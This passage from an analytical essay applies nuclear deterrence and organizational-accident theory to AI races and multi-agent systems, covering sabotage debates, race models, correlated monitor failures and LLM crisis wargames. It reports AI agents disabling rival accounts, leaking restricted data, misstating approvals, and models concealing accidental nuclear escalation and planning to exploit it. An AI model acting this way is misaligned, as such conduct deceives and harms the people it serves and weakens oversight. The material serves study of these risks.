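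Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the racing state, and that if sabotaged it would lose only the 5 it has already invested. Under the formula, the probability of successful sabotage would have to exceed 100/105, or about 95 percent, before the state gave up. Such a state is hard to deter because, like an agent with a good backup, it risks little by trying.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have affected. Developers could switch off the power before an attack spread, or restore an earlier version of a damaged model. In two tabletop exercises about AI competition, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. MIRI calls this a limited sample. If sabotage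 only delays a project, states would have to threaten broader punishment to deter it, which carries a greater risk of war.

It is also hard to say what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. MIRI replies that progress towards this is gradual, so a state could approach it in steps that are each too small to justify a bombing. The last steps might also happen too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that vague threats can deter too. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be.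 They add that nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

The power grid is a weaker example than it looks, because an attack on it would be obvious once the lights went out, and the attacker and the victim would agree that someone had crossed a line. A gradual increase in the share of research that AI does has no comparable moment when both sides would agree on that. Hendrycks and Khoja's remedy is for states to let each other inspect their data centres. MIRI argues that this is circular if states must first threaten sabotage to win the right to inspect, because the threat depends on the information that inspections would provide.

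A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project may itself fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. In that case Waltz's logic holds, but it protects the AI project rather than the state trying to stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They describe it as preemption, not retaliation, so it needs neither a second strike nor certainty about who carried out the sabotage. In the terms used here it is prevention, because the rival is getting stronger but is not about to attack. They also argue that the race itself creates the pressure to strike, and that giving clear warnings and escalating in small steps is safer than leaving states to improvise. They add that a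 rival that races anyway has to spend money on protection and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

These replies make a reasonable case for sabotage as a policy, but a weaker case that deterrence would keep the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had come close to a bomb before the air strikes of June 2025, despite years of sabotage and threats.

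*Against racing to AGI* concludes that MAIM could still slow the most advanced projects for a while, but not for good, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If security improves so much that covert sabotage stops working, missiles would be the only option left, and a mistaken belief about what a data centre contains could start a war. MAIM also deters only governments that already accept that a training run can provoke an attack.

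Mazarr would rather make each country's AI systems hard to destroy, by dispersing, concealing and defending them, while both governments promise not to attack each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, drawing on what stabilised relations between the superpowers in the Cold War. Resilience is closer to Waltz's position than MAIM is, but it works only if a country can survive being second in the AI race. Mazarr thinks it can, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The two sides disagree about deterrence largely because they disagree about how suddenly AI will improve.

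### A race in which waiting is no protection

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) formally models the more sudden case. Two players race to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy gets nearly everything. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer equally.

An example shows how the model works. Suppose the prize is worth 50, deploying costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.9, and a disaster would cost each player 1,000. The player that goes first expects

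0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = −65,

while the one that comes second gets no prize but still bears the risk, and expects

−0.1 × 1,000 = −100.

Both results are terrible, but going first is better by 35. If the disaster were a loss of 10,000, the results would be −965 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 35, because both results include the disaster and it cancels out. With these numbers, a player prefers to lead whenever the prize exceeds about 11, but the expected gain from deployment exceeds the expected loss only when the prize exceeds about 122. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". It grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

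Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives unharmed if its second-strike capability deters its rival. The possible damage then counts only against attacking, so the greater the damage, the more cautious states are, as Waltz said. In the AGI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so there is no credible second strike and waiting does not make a player safer.

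The result also depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will accelerate by default, so he compares going first with coming second. He acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025 by modelling the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

A small addition to Tan's model, which is a reconstruction, shows how much this matters. Let *w* be the probability that the rival deploys if the first player holds back. Waiting is then worth −100 × *w* and going first is worth −65, so going first is better only if *w* is above 0.65. If the payoff from disaster is −10,000 instead of −100, *w* has to be above 0.965. A larger disaster therefore does make a player more willing to wait, unless the rival is certain to deploy.

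The American officers who favoured preventive war in the 1950s had that kind of certainty about the Soviet Union. *Against racing to AGI* rejects such certainty about AI, arguing that no state is guaranteed to race and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to do the same. If so, whether the two sides fall into Tan's trap depends partly on what each believes about the other, not only on the technology.

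The model also applies to smaller conflicts between agents. Harm deters an attacker only to the extent that holding back avoids it. Suppose two firms' agents rely on the same cloud service, and an attack by either might bring it down for both. This shared danger will restrain them if each expects the other to hold back. But an agent that expects an attack anyway will suffer the outage whatever it does, so the prospect of an outage gives it no reason to wait.

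### What an engineer can supply

Tan proposes two remedies that work together. The first makes unsafe deployment more expensive by requiring a developer to post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys a system without independent safety certification. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the disaster, and Tan admits nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe. The second remedy is to share the prize, which weakens the motive to go first. In the example above, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 48 percent.

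A deposit is much more practical for ordinary agents. Suppose two firms' agents trade on a platform that holds a deposit of 20 from each firm, and that an agent could gain 1 by attacking the other. Any chance above 1/21, or about 5 percent, of losing the deposit would deter the agent, even if it had a perfect backup and restoration cost nothing, because a backup can't recover the money. The agent must still be built to take the firm's losses into account, and the platform must be able to tell who attacked.

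Engineers can also meet Waltz's condition that a force should not have to fire early in response to a false alarm, and agents may have an advantage over nuclear states in meeting it. A government that fears losing its missiles within minutes has little time to check a warning. A firm with a secure offline backup can still respond later, so it can let its agents wait an hour or a day and ask a person before they hit back. But the firm has to accept whatever damage the attack does in the meantime.

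Verification is harder. An engineer can show a rival the rules written around an agent, such as a spending limit or required approval for actions outside the firm's network. The rival learns less about what the model will decide within those rules, and the firm could replace the model after the inspection. Tan's analysis suggests that even reliable monitoring has limits. It calms a race while both sides are far from the finish, because each can see that it has time. Near the end it may make the race more dangerous, because a player that sees its rival about to win has a reason to rush out an unsafe system.

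Even where engineers could make an agent sensitive to losses, its owner may not want them to. In the game of Chicken, the driver who seems unable to swerve wins. A firm whose agents visibly ignore losses might get its way against a firm whose agents are careful, so competition could reward the recklessness that Waltz thought states would avoid. Each firm controls only its own agents, so a platform, industry body or government would have to enforce a common standard.

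Other conditions depend almost entirely on the situation. Engineers can't control how much a rival stands to gain from an attack, whether it believes conflict is inevitable, or whether the first mover can win everything at once. They also can't design a punishment for an opponent with nothing to lose. Waltz's argument is most convincing for agents that belong to known firms with money, customers and a reputation at stake. A stolen model run by an anonymous group on rented computers has none of these. Even if it were trained to weigh the consequences of an attack perfectly, it might correctly conclude that retaliation would do it little harm.

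## The case that AI agent systems fail as organizations do

Training every agent to weigh losses would meet Waltz's condition, at least for each agent individually. It would not answer Sagan's argument that the danger comes from how armed forces divide work, pass on information and reward people. A company that runs many agents also has to divide their work, pass information between them and score the results.

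*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares a system of language-model agents with an ordinary firm. Managers set a firm's goals and contracts shape its incentives, while in an agent system the user or provider sets the goals and a reward function takes the place of the contract. Xian and colleagues also warn that agent systems and firms remain fundamentally different. The paper is about reliability rather than conflict, so matching Sagan's mechanisms to agents is largely a reconstruction.

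### Limited information and learned habits

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and an agent remembers nothing from earlier jobs unless its designers give it a memory. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, calls this directly analogous to bounded rationality in people. Dividing a job among several agents narrows each one's view further.

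Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured some of the consequences. They built five simulated business workflows, ran them with ten models from seven vendors, and analysed 1,158 runs. In one workflow, five service agents deal with the same customer in turn. Each may pay compensation up to its own limit, but the company also caps their combined payments.

| Workflow | Failure | Share of runs |
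|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | Payments together exceeded the company's cap | 78% of 60 |
| Incident review | Reviewer wrongly blamed a supplier after a powerful executive did so | 20% of 120 |
| Sales discount | Email to the customer misstated the discount's approval status | 25% of 150 |
| Request for staff data | Restricted information reached someone with no right to it | 78% of 90 |
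| Contract review | Contract bypassed the reviewer who had the relevant policy | 62% of 240 |

A lack of information explains only part of this. The service agents could look up earlier payments, but they did so less often under stronger pressure to perform. In the staff-data workflow, the agent holding the data had a channel for checking what the requester could see, but never used it for that purpose in 90 runs. This looks like the "satisficing" that Sagan described.

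AI agent systems resemble organizations less when it comes to finding out what went wrong. At Malmstrom in 1962, someone altered the evidence before investigators could use it, whereas a company can record every message its agents send. Ma and colleagues gave an auditing agent the records of 100 runs, and it found all 44 planted failures. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs, so someone still has to decide which reports matter.

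Agents rely on learned habits much as Sagan's organizations relied on standard procedures. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a video game called CoinRun, in which agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran to the end and ignored the coin. Soviet crews made a similar mistake when they built missile sites in Cuba the way they built them at home.

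A company can retrain a model and replace every copy within days, while the American air force took years to give up its plan for overseas bomber bases. But an update can also give every copy the same flaw. Agents are also less dependable than soldiers at keeping to their assigned roles. Xian and colleagues note that agents do this inconsistently over long exchanges, so a company cannot count on them to follow a good procedure just because it wrote one down.

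### Scores and conflicting instructions

Goal displacement carries over easily to AI agents, because a company has to give them some measure of success. In the compensation workflow, stronger performance pressure led agents to make larger payments and fewer checks. In the incident review, agents investigated least in the condition that most encouraged a quick resolution. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by giving agents roles in a business, without designing the groups to get around the models' safety training.

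Agents have no careers or budgets to protect, so a company can change their scoring criteria in an afternoon, whereas it took outside pressure to make the air force take missiles seriously. But someone has to notice that the criteria are wrong, which is difficult when the agents are scoring well.

Agents can show something like deference to rank even though they have no careers. In the incident review, the same false claim came either from an intern or from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. The reviewer wrongly blamed the supplier in 1.7 percent of runs when the intern made the claim and in 20 percent when the vice-president did. It also opened fewer records when the claim came from the vice-president. A follow-up suggested that the power mattered more than the title, but it had only 12 runs per condition, so the difference could be due to chance.

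Sagan also argued that groups within an organization fight over policy. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade-press account, the agents took one another's interference for deliberate obstruction and escalated, for example by disabling rival accounts.

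This experiment is in some ways cleaner evidence for Sagan than his own cases. Three officers who disagree may differ in temperament, but these agents differed only in their instructions and what they experienced afterwards. The researchers deliberately chose incompatible instructions after seeing similar behaviour in real use, so the experiment cannot show how often companies create such conflicts. A manager who noticed the problem could probably also have ended it by choosing one language.

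### A false report among five monitors

Interactive complexity and tight coupling, the two conditions in Perrow's theory, could arise in a multi-agent system. Suppose the shipping company has five monitoring agents, and a fault in a log file makes harmless traffic from a competitor's server look like an intrusion. One agent posts a warning on a shared channel. The other four read it, look at the same log and agree. A coordinating agent counts five reports and knocks the server offline. The competitor's agents detect a real attack and hit back, which seems to confirm the first warning.

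The complexity comes from two sensible features. Engineers added the shared channel to avoid duplicated work, and used five monitors so that each could catch the others' mistakes. But the channel turned one monitor's mistake into five reports. The system is also tightly coupled, because the coordinating agent acts before anyone can open the log.

Suppose that 1 percent of suspicious traffic comes from a real attack. A monitor reports an attack in 90 percent of real cases and 10 percent of harmless ones, so one report multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8 percent. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 9⁵ = 59,049 and raise the probability to 99.8 percent. But if four monitors repeat the first, the probability is still about 8 percent, and a coordinating agent that treats the five reports as independent will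 wrongly put it at 99.8 percent.

Removing the shared channel helps only if the monitors make different mistakes. Suppose all of them run on one model that misreads 5 percent of harmless traffic in the same way. All the monitors will then raise a false alarm together at least 5 percent of the time. Even if they never miss a real attack, a unanimous report can multiply the odds by at most 1 / 0.05 = 20, so the probability of an attack cannot exceed

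20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 0.17,

or 17 percent. This limit is the same for five monitors and for five hundred.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the same two causes of false consensus: conformity among agents and a shared model. Several experiments support the first. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), researchers gave language models false claims about invented people. Gemini Pro accepted a claim 11 percent of the time after one report, 59 percent after three copies of it, and every time after three differently worded versions. When the researchers added a note explaining where the reports came from, Gemini Pro accepted none of the claims. Nobody in the shipping company has written such a note, though it would be an easy remedy.

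Reviewing the evidence again may not help either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents reading a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked large groups of agents to recommend unfamiliar songs. Agents that could see earlier recommendation counts followed one another far more than people generally do, and their groups were worse at correcting themselves.

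*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports a more hopeful effect from adding observers, agents with no evidence of their own. Honest agents kept passing on a false report even after the agent that invented it had left. Adding observers made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but did not lead it to the right one. That may be enough for a group deciding whether to retaliate, since the group needs only enough doubt to wait.

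### Why more checkers may add little

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. They used a standard formula for how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

Here *n* is the number of judges, and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, so they were equivalent to 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5, independent judges. The effective number stays below 1 / 0.206, or about 4.9, no matter how many judges with this correlation a company adds. The formula measures how much independent information the judges provide, not how often a majority will be right.

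Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each judged correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges, although their majority vote was right 93 percent of the time. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90 to 91.5 percent. This more diverse group was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

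Other tasks show a similar pattern. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents using the same model forecast events about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters, and did no better as a group than one agent alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) studied programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The extra programs still helped, but a company that assumed independence would have greatly overestimated its safety.

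### Measurement and analogy

Some of the work on organizational failure among agents relies on scenarios, which help engineers decide what to test but provide no evidence of how likely such failures are. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) worked out scenarios for an electricity grid and a welfare system, including one in which trading agents follow one another and destabilize the energy market.

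In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) sorted documented failures of working agents by whether they involved single agents, groups, teams that include people, or whole fleets. They found 82 percent involved more than one of these levels. This is closer to measurement, but the figure depends on their own categories and on which failures became public.

A larger study by Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of agents working in seven multi-agent frameworks. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they found 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes and inadequate checking. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes a conclusion much like Sagan's, that even sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically in a flawed organization. But a list of failures cannot show how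 many of them a better model would have avoided in the same structure.

Ma and colleagues address this more directly by running the same workflows with different models. In four of the five workflows, every model failed at least once, and no model was safest in all five, so the structure clearly mattered. The model mattered too, since some models exceeded the compensation cap in a third of their runs and others in every run.

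Ma and colleagues built these workflows to expose particular risks, so the failure rates are not estimates for real companies. The failures were overspending and leaked information, not attacks. Later steps often stopped an error from spreading, and in the discount workflow they caught 60 of 96 misstatements before they reached the customer. Someone who shares Waltz's view could reasonably compare these caught errors with the false alarms that never led to nuclear war.

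### 1,200 agents and 719,400 pairs

Agents can also be far more numerous than nuclear states. Nine states make 36 pairs, while 1,200 agents make

1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400.

Suppose each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of clashing on any given day. Nine states would then clash about once in 76 years. If the 719,400 pairs of agents were independent, the chance of at least one clash on a given day would be

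1 − 0.999999^719,400 ≈ 0.51.

Now suppose that all the agents run on one model and clash only when a single fault affects every pair. The average is still about 0.72 clashes a day, but all 719,400 pairs clash on the same day, one day in a million. A company could probably repair one clash every day or two, but 719,400 at once might destroy it. Counting pairs gives the right average but doesn't show this difference. Real systems probably fall between the two cases, and a new version of the model can change the risk for every pair at once.

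Counting pairs also misses failures that need more than two agents. If the compensation cap is $40 and three agents each pay $15, any two stay within the cap, but all three together exceed it. Telukunta and colleagues cite experiments with 24 to 200 agents in which the groups developed biases that no single agent had.

Copies of one model may also all make the same choice, with none of them objecting. In the more alarming account of the Soviet submarine in 1962, Arkhipov disagreed with his captain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any agent in one of the 2026 incidents tried to report or stop the swarm.

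Speed makes these problems harder to contain. If every agent that receives a false report passes it to one new agent every ten seconds, the number of agents with the report doubles each time, and all 1,200 have it in less than two minutes. Anthropic warns that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that interacting agents create dependencies that are hard to understand, which makes it harder to predict how a cyber incident will spread or escalate.

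Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, partly so that states could learn to live with them. A company can deploy a thousand agents before it has learned how ten behave together. But it can also correct them just as quickly, or make them wait before they act, so the company partly controls how fast the system moves.

### Drift in the companies that build agents

Sagan's theory applies to AI companies with less adjustment, because they are organizations of people. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Normalization of deviance occurs when people depart from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to regard the departure as normal.

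Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets before 1986, and each safe flight made it seem more acceptable. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Managers approved the launch anyway, and all seven astronauts died. Waltz expected fear of disaster to make the owners of nuclear weapons careful. The shuttle managers had every reason to fear a disaster, but they sincerely believed the launch was safe.

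Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift and argue that all of them are present in AI development:

- Pressure to produce makes people who urge caution prove that there is a danger. AI companies compete with one another, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security.
- Past success looks like proof of safety. A company may take an uneventful release as evidence that its tests were good enough and that the next, more capable model will be safe.
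- Divisions within the organization keep warnings from people who could act on them. Safety researchers and product managers work in different teams with different incentives.
- Outside oversight loses its independence. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX for the American aviation regulator, and AI companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies.

This argument is an analogy, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All of them ended badly, so they show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. AI companies also discuss their own risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did. When a company revises its safety policy, it may be drifting or learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether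 such revisions follow new safety findings or competitive events, but have not yet done so.

The same drift could affect a company that uses agents. If the shipping company's agents probe outside servers ten times and nobody complains, the staff may stop investigating the probes, and the eleventh server might belong to a competitor whose agents retaliate.

### Organizational design as a remedy

Waites uses organization theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion than Sagan. Human institutions already assume that individuals make mistakes and have conflicting interests, so they separate duties and have people check one another to get reliable work. He built a system in which one agent drafts a document, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The third agent cannot read the sources because it has no access to the files, whereas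 a human reviewer could ignore a rule against looking at them.

Over 474 writing tasks, the checking agent classified 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated and sent them back. Successful tasks took an average of 4.3 rounds. When the system received a task that it could complete only by making things up, it first tried to fabricate, but over five rounds it shifted to refusing and suggesting alternatives. These results show that the checks were active, but Waites did not compare the system with one that lacked this structure, so they do not show that the checks made the documents more reliable. All the agents also came from one model family, and the system drafted the paper about itself under his direction.

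Ma and colleagues tested repairs directly. In the incident review, they added an independent check of the evidence before the official report, and the reviewer never blamed the supplier in 20 new runs. Across all five workflows, the original failures recurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all in the discount workflow. This is stronger evidence that design can help. However, the tests used only one model setup, and audits of the repaired workflows produced 30 further findings.

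The shipping company could apply the same approach to its monitors by giving each one different evidence, hiding the others' conclusions from it until it has reported, and recording which reports rest on first-hand observation. This would stop one mistake from being counted as five confirmations. The monitors would still share any blind spots in their common model, so the company would also need a check that does not use a language model, such as a rule that no agent may act against an outside server until a person has read the log.

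Loosening the coupling would help too. Waites retells the economist Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers who assemble watches from 1,000 parts. One must start again after any interruption, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit in hand. With a 1 percent chance of interruption at each part, the first finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts, while the second completes a unit nine times in ten. An agent system that works in separate units, with a pause between them, could likewise lose one unit's work without the error spreading to the others.

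Some structures that work for people will not work for agents. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the direct evidence on how to organize agent teams contradictory, so putting a manager agent in charge is not a reliable remedy. Pierucci and colleagues propose monitoring agents while they work, rewarding those that follow the rules and penalizing those that break them. This organizational remedy relies on Waltz's assumption that actors respond to penalties.

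Managers may also undo a good design. After a year in which nothing went wrong, they may remove a check that slows the work, especially if a competitor works faster without one. Barkett and colleagues therefore want AI companies to have safety teams that can stop a release and that managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule.

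## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

Waltz's argument applies to AI agents only if the models behind them hold back when a fight would do them serious harm. His answer to Sagan about accidents also requires the models to question an alarming event before responding to it. Researchers have tested behaviour close to both by having language models play national leaders in invented crises. A single model usually represents a whole state in these games, so the results are more informative about individual decision-makers than about teams of agents that resemble Sagan's organizations.

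### Early wargames

Later studies often cite *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each run, one model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a crisis, and that none reduced tensions over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Violent and nuclear actions were still rare, and peaceful ones were more common. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI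 Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when the details of the scenario changed.

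### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. One of the two invented states had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

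On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (its signal) and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice first.

The models chose from 30 actions described only in words. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions and 450 for a limited nuclear strike. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a larger gap between the two actions brought a larger gain. A lead of five points won the game.

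Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident. That level began at 125 on the escalation ladder, with a public hint that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When an accident occurred, the program moved the action one to three steps up the ladder. It reported the accident only to the side that had it, so the opponent saw an unexplained escalation.

Payne had already compared models from the same three companies in 2025, in a tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. The tournament used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models cooperated even when this badly hurt their results, and Claude adapted to its opponent. Payne saw similar styles in the nuclear games.

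### How opponents responded to nuclear threats

Payne found 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of them. After actions scored at 450 or more, they de-escalated even less often, 18 percent of the time according to his main text but 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) according to his breakdown by model. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 33 percent. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" worked 27 percent of the time.

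The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. Their mildest action was to return their forces to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, about 7 percent of their choices. In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use. That figure appears to include threats against cities that scored above 450 but involved no launch, so actual nuclear strikes may have been less common.

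These results seem to count against Waltz, who expected nuclear danger to make states careful, but the 25 percent figure lacks a comparison with how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military actions. If that rate were 10 percent, nuclear threats would have had some effect, but if it were 40 percent, they would have made matters worse.

The figure also measures something different from deterrence in Waltz's sense. Many of the threats in the game were meant to make an opponent stop an advance or give up ground, which Schelling called compellence. An attack that a model never attempted because of the risk of retaliation would not appear in the count.

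A defender of Waltz could also point out that the models deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once in about 650 decisions. Claude often threatened cities but never went further. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use in 40 turns. The match between two Claude players reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh, even though each side rated the other's threats as credible. Credible threats were therefore not enough to make both sides cautious.

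### How deadlines reversed the ranking

Nine games had no deadline, and in the other twelve the side with more territory at a fixed turn would win. The models' records, leaving out games against themselves, were very different in the two groups:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 8 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 6 wins, 6 losses |
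| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 4 wins, 8 losses |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and kept to it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear use in every game. On the last turn of one game, when it was behind, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won the game.

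This is the danger that the threshold formula showed for an attacker that expects disaster unless it strikes.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the effect of a known ending more cleanly. Two models repeatedly chose whether to attack or wait, and any attack ended the game. The best result was to attack while the other waited, followed by both waiting, then both attacking, and the worst was to wait while the other attacked. He ran 80 games of each version, divided equally among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini:

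| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players, who know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

Game theory predicts the result for ten rounds. In the last round, the players have no future cooperation to protect, so each attacks. If both know this, they also gain nothing from restraint in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gemini worked through this argument explicitly. Claude Sonnet started no wars in the basic game, but all of its games with a known number of rounds ended in war.

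The three-player result also fits Waltz's view that a world of two great powers is more stable than one with several. But the game is a poor test of nuclear deterrence, because an attack ends play before the victim can retaliate.

The effect of deadlines in Payne's games is harder to isolate because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. One involved a feared nuclear first strike and another the survival of the government, and these might have led to more escalation even without a deadline. The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's results, chance would still produce a split this uneven about 6 percent of the time.

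### Accidents that nobody admitted

The accidents in Payne's experiment are the part most relevant to Sagan. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. These counts don't measure how often real systems fail, because Payne set the odds himself. The odds also depended on how much risk of miscalculation the model had reported, so a model that rated the risk as low had fewer accidents. The models' responses to the accidents are more informative than the number of accidents.

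When a model's action escalated by accident, the program told the model and prompted it to consider telling the opponent. No model ever did, and some planned to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2, for example, wrote that one of its accidents had opened a "madman" window, because its opponent might now think the model was willing to escalate unpredictably.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. But an opponent that assumed Claude had meant to escalate would usually have been right at the higher nuclear levels, where Claude's actions exceeded its signals about 65 percent of the time. If 10 percent of its actions there were accidents, accidents could explain at most 10 of every 65 such cases, or about 15 percent.

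The same assumption was riskier with GPT-5.2, which exceeded its signals on only about 10 percent of turns. When a player that rarely bluffs exceeds its signals, its opponent has more reason to suspect an accident.

There may also have been a rational reason to stay silent. An attacker can easily claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, so the claim proves little. This is the problem of private information that Fearon described. But staying silent also gave up any chance of calming the opponent. India, by contrast, acknowledged its accidental missile launch in 2022.

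Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning. In another, it had chosen several tactical strikes and written that they would be "strictly limited" to military targets. The program raised both choices to all-out war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these two attacks as GPT-5.2's own choices, but his main text attributes them to accidents. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately, in a game whose instructions warned that the enemy was about to strike.

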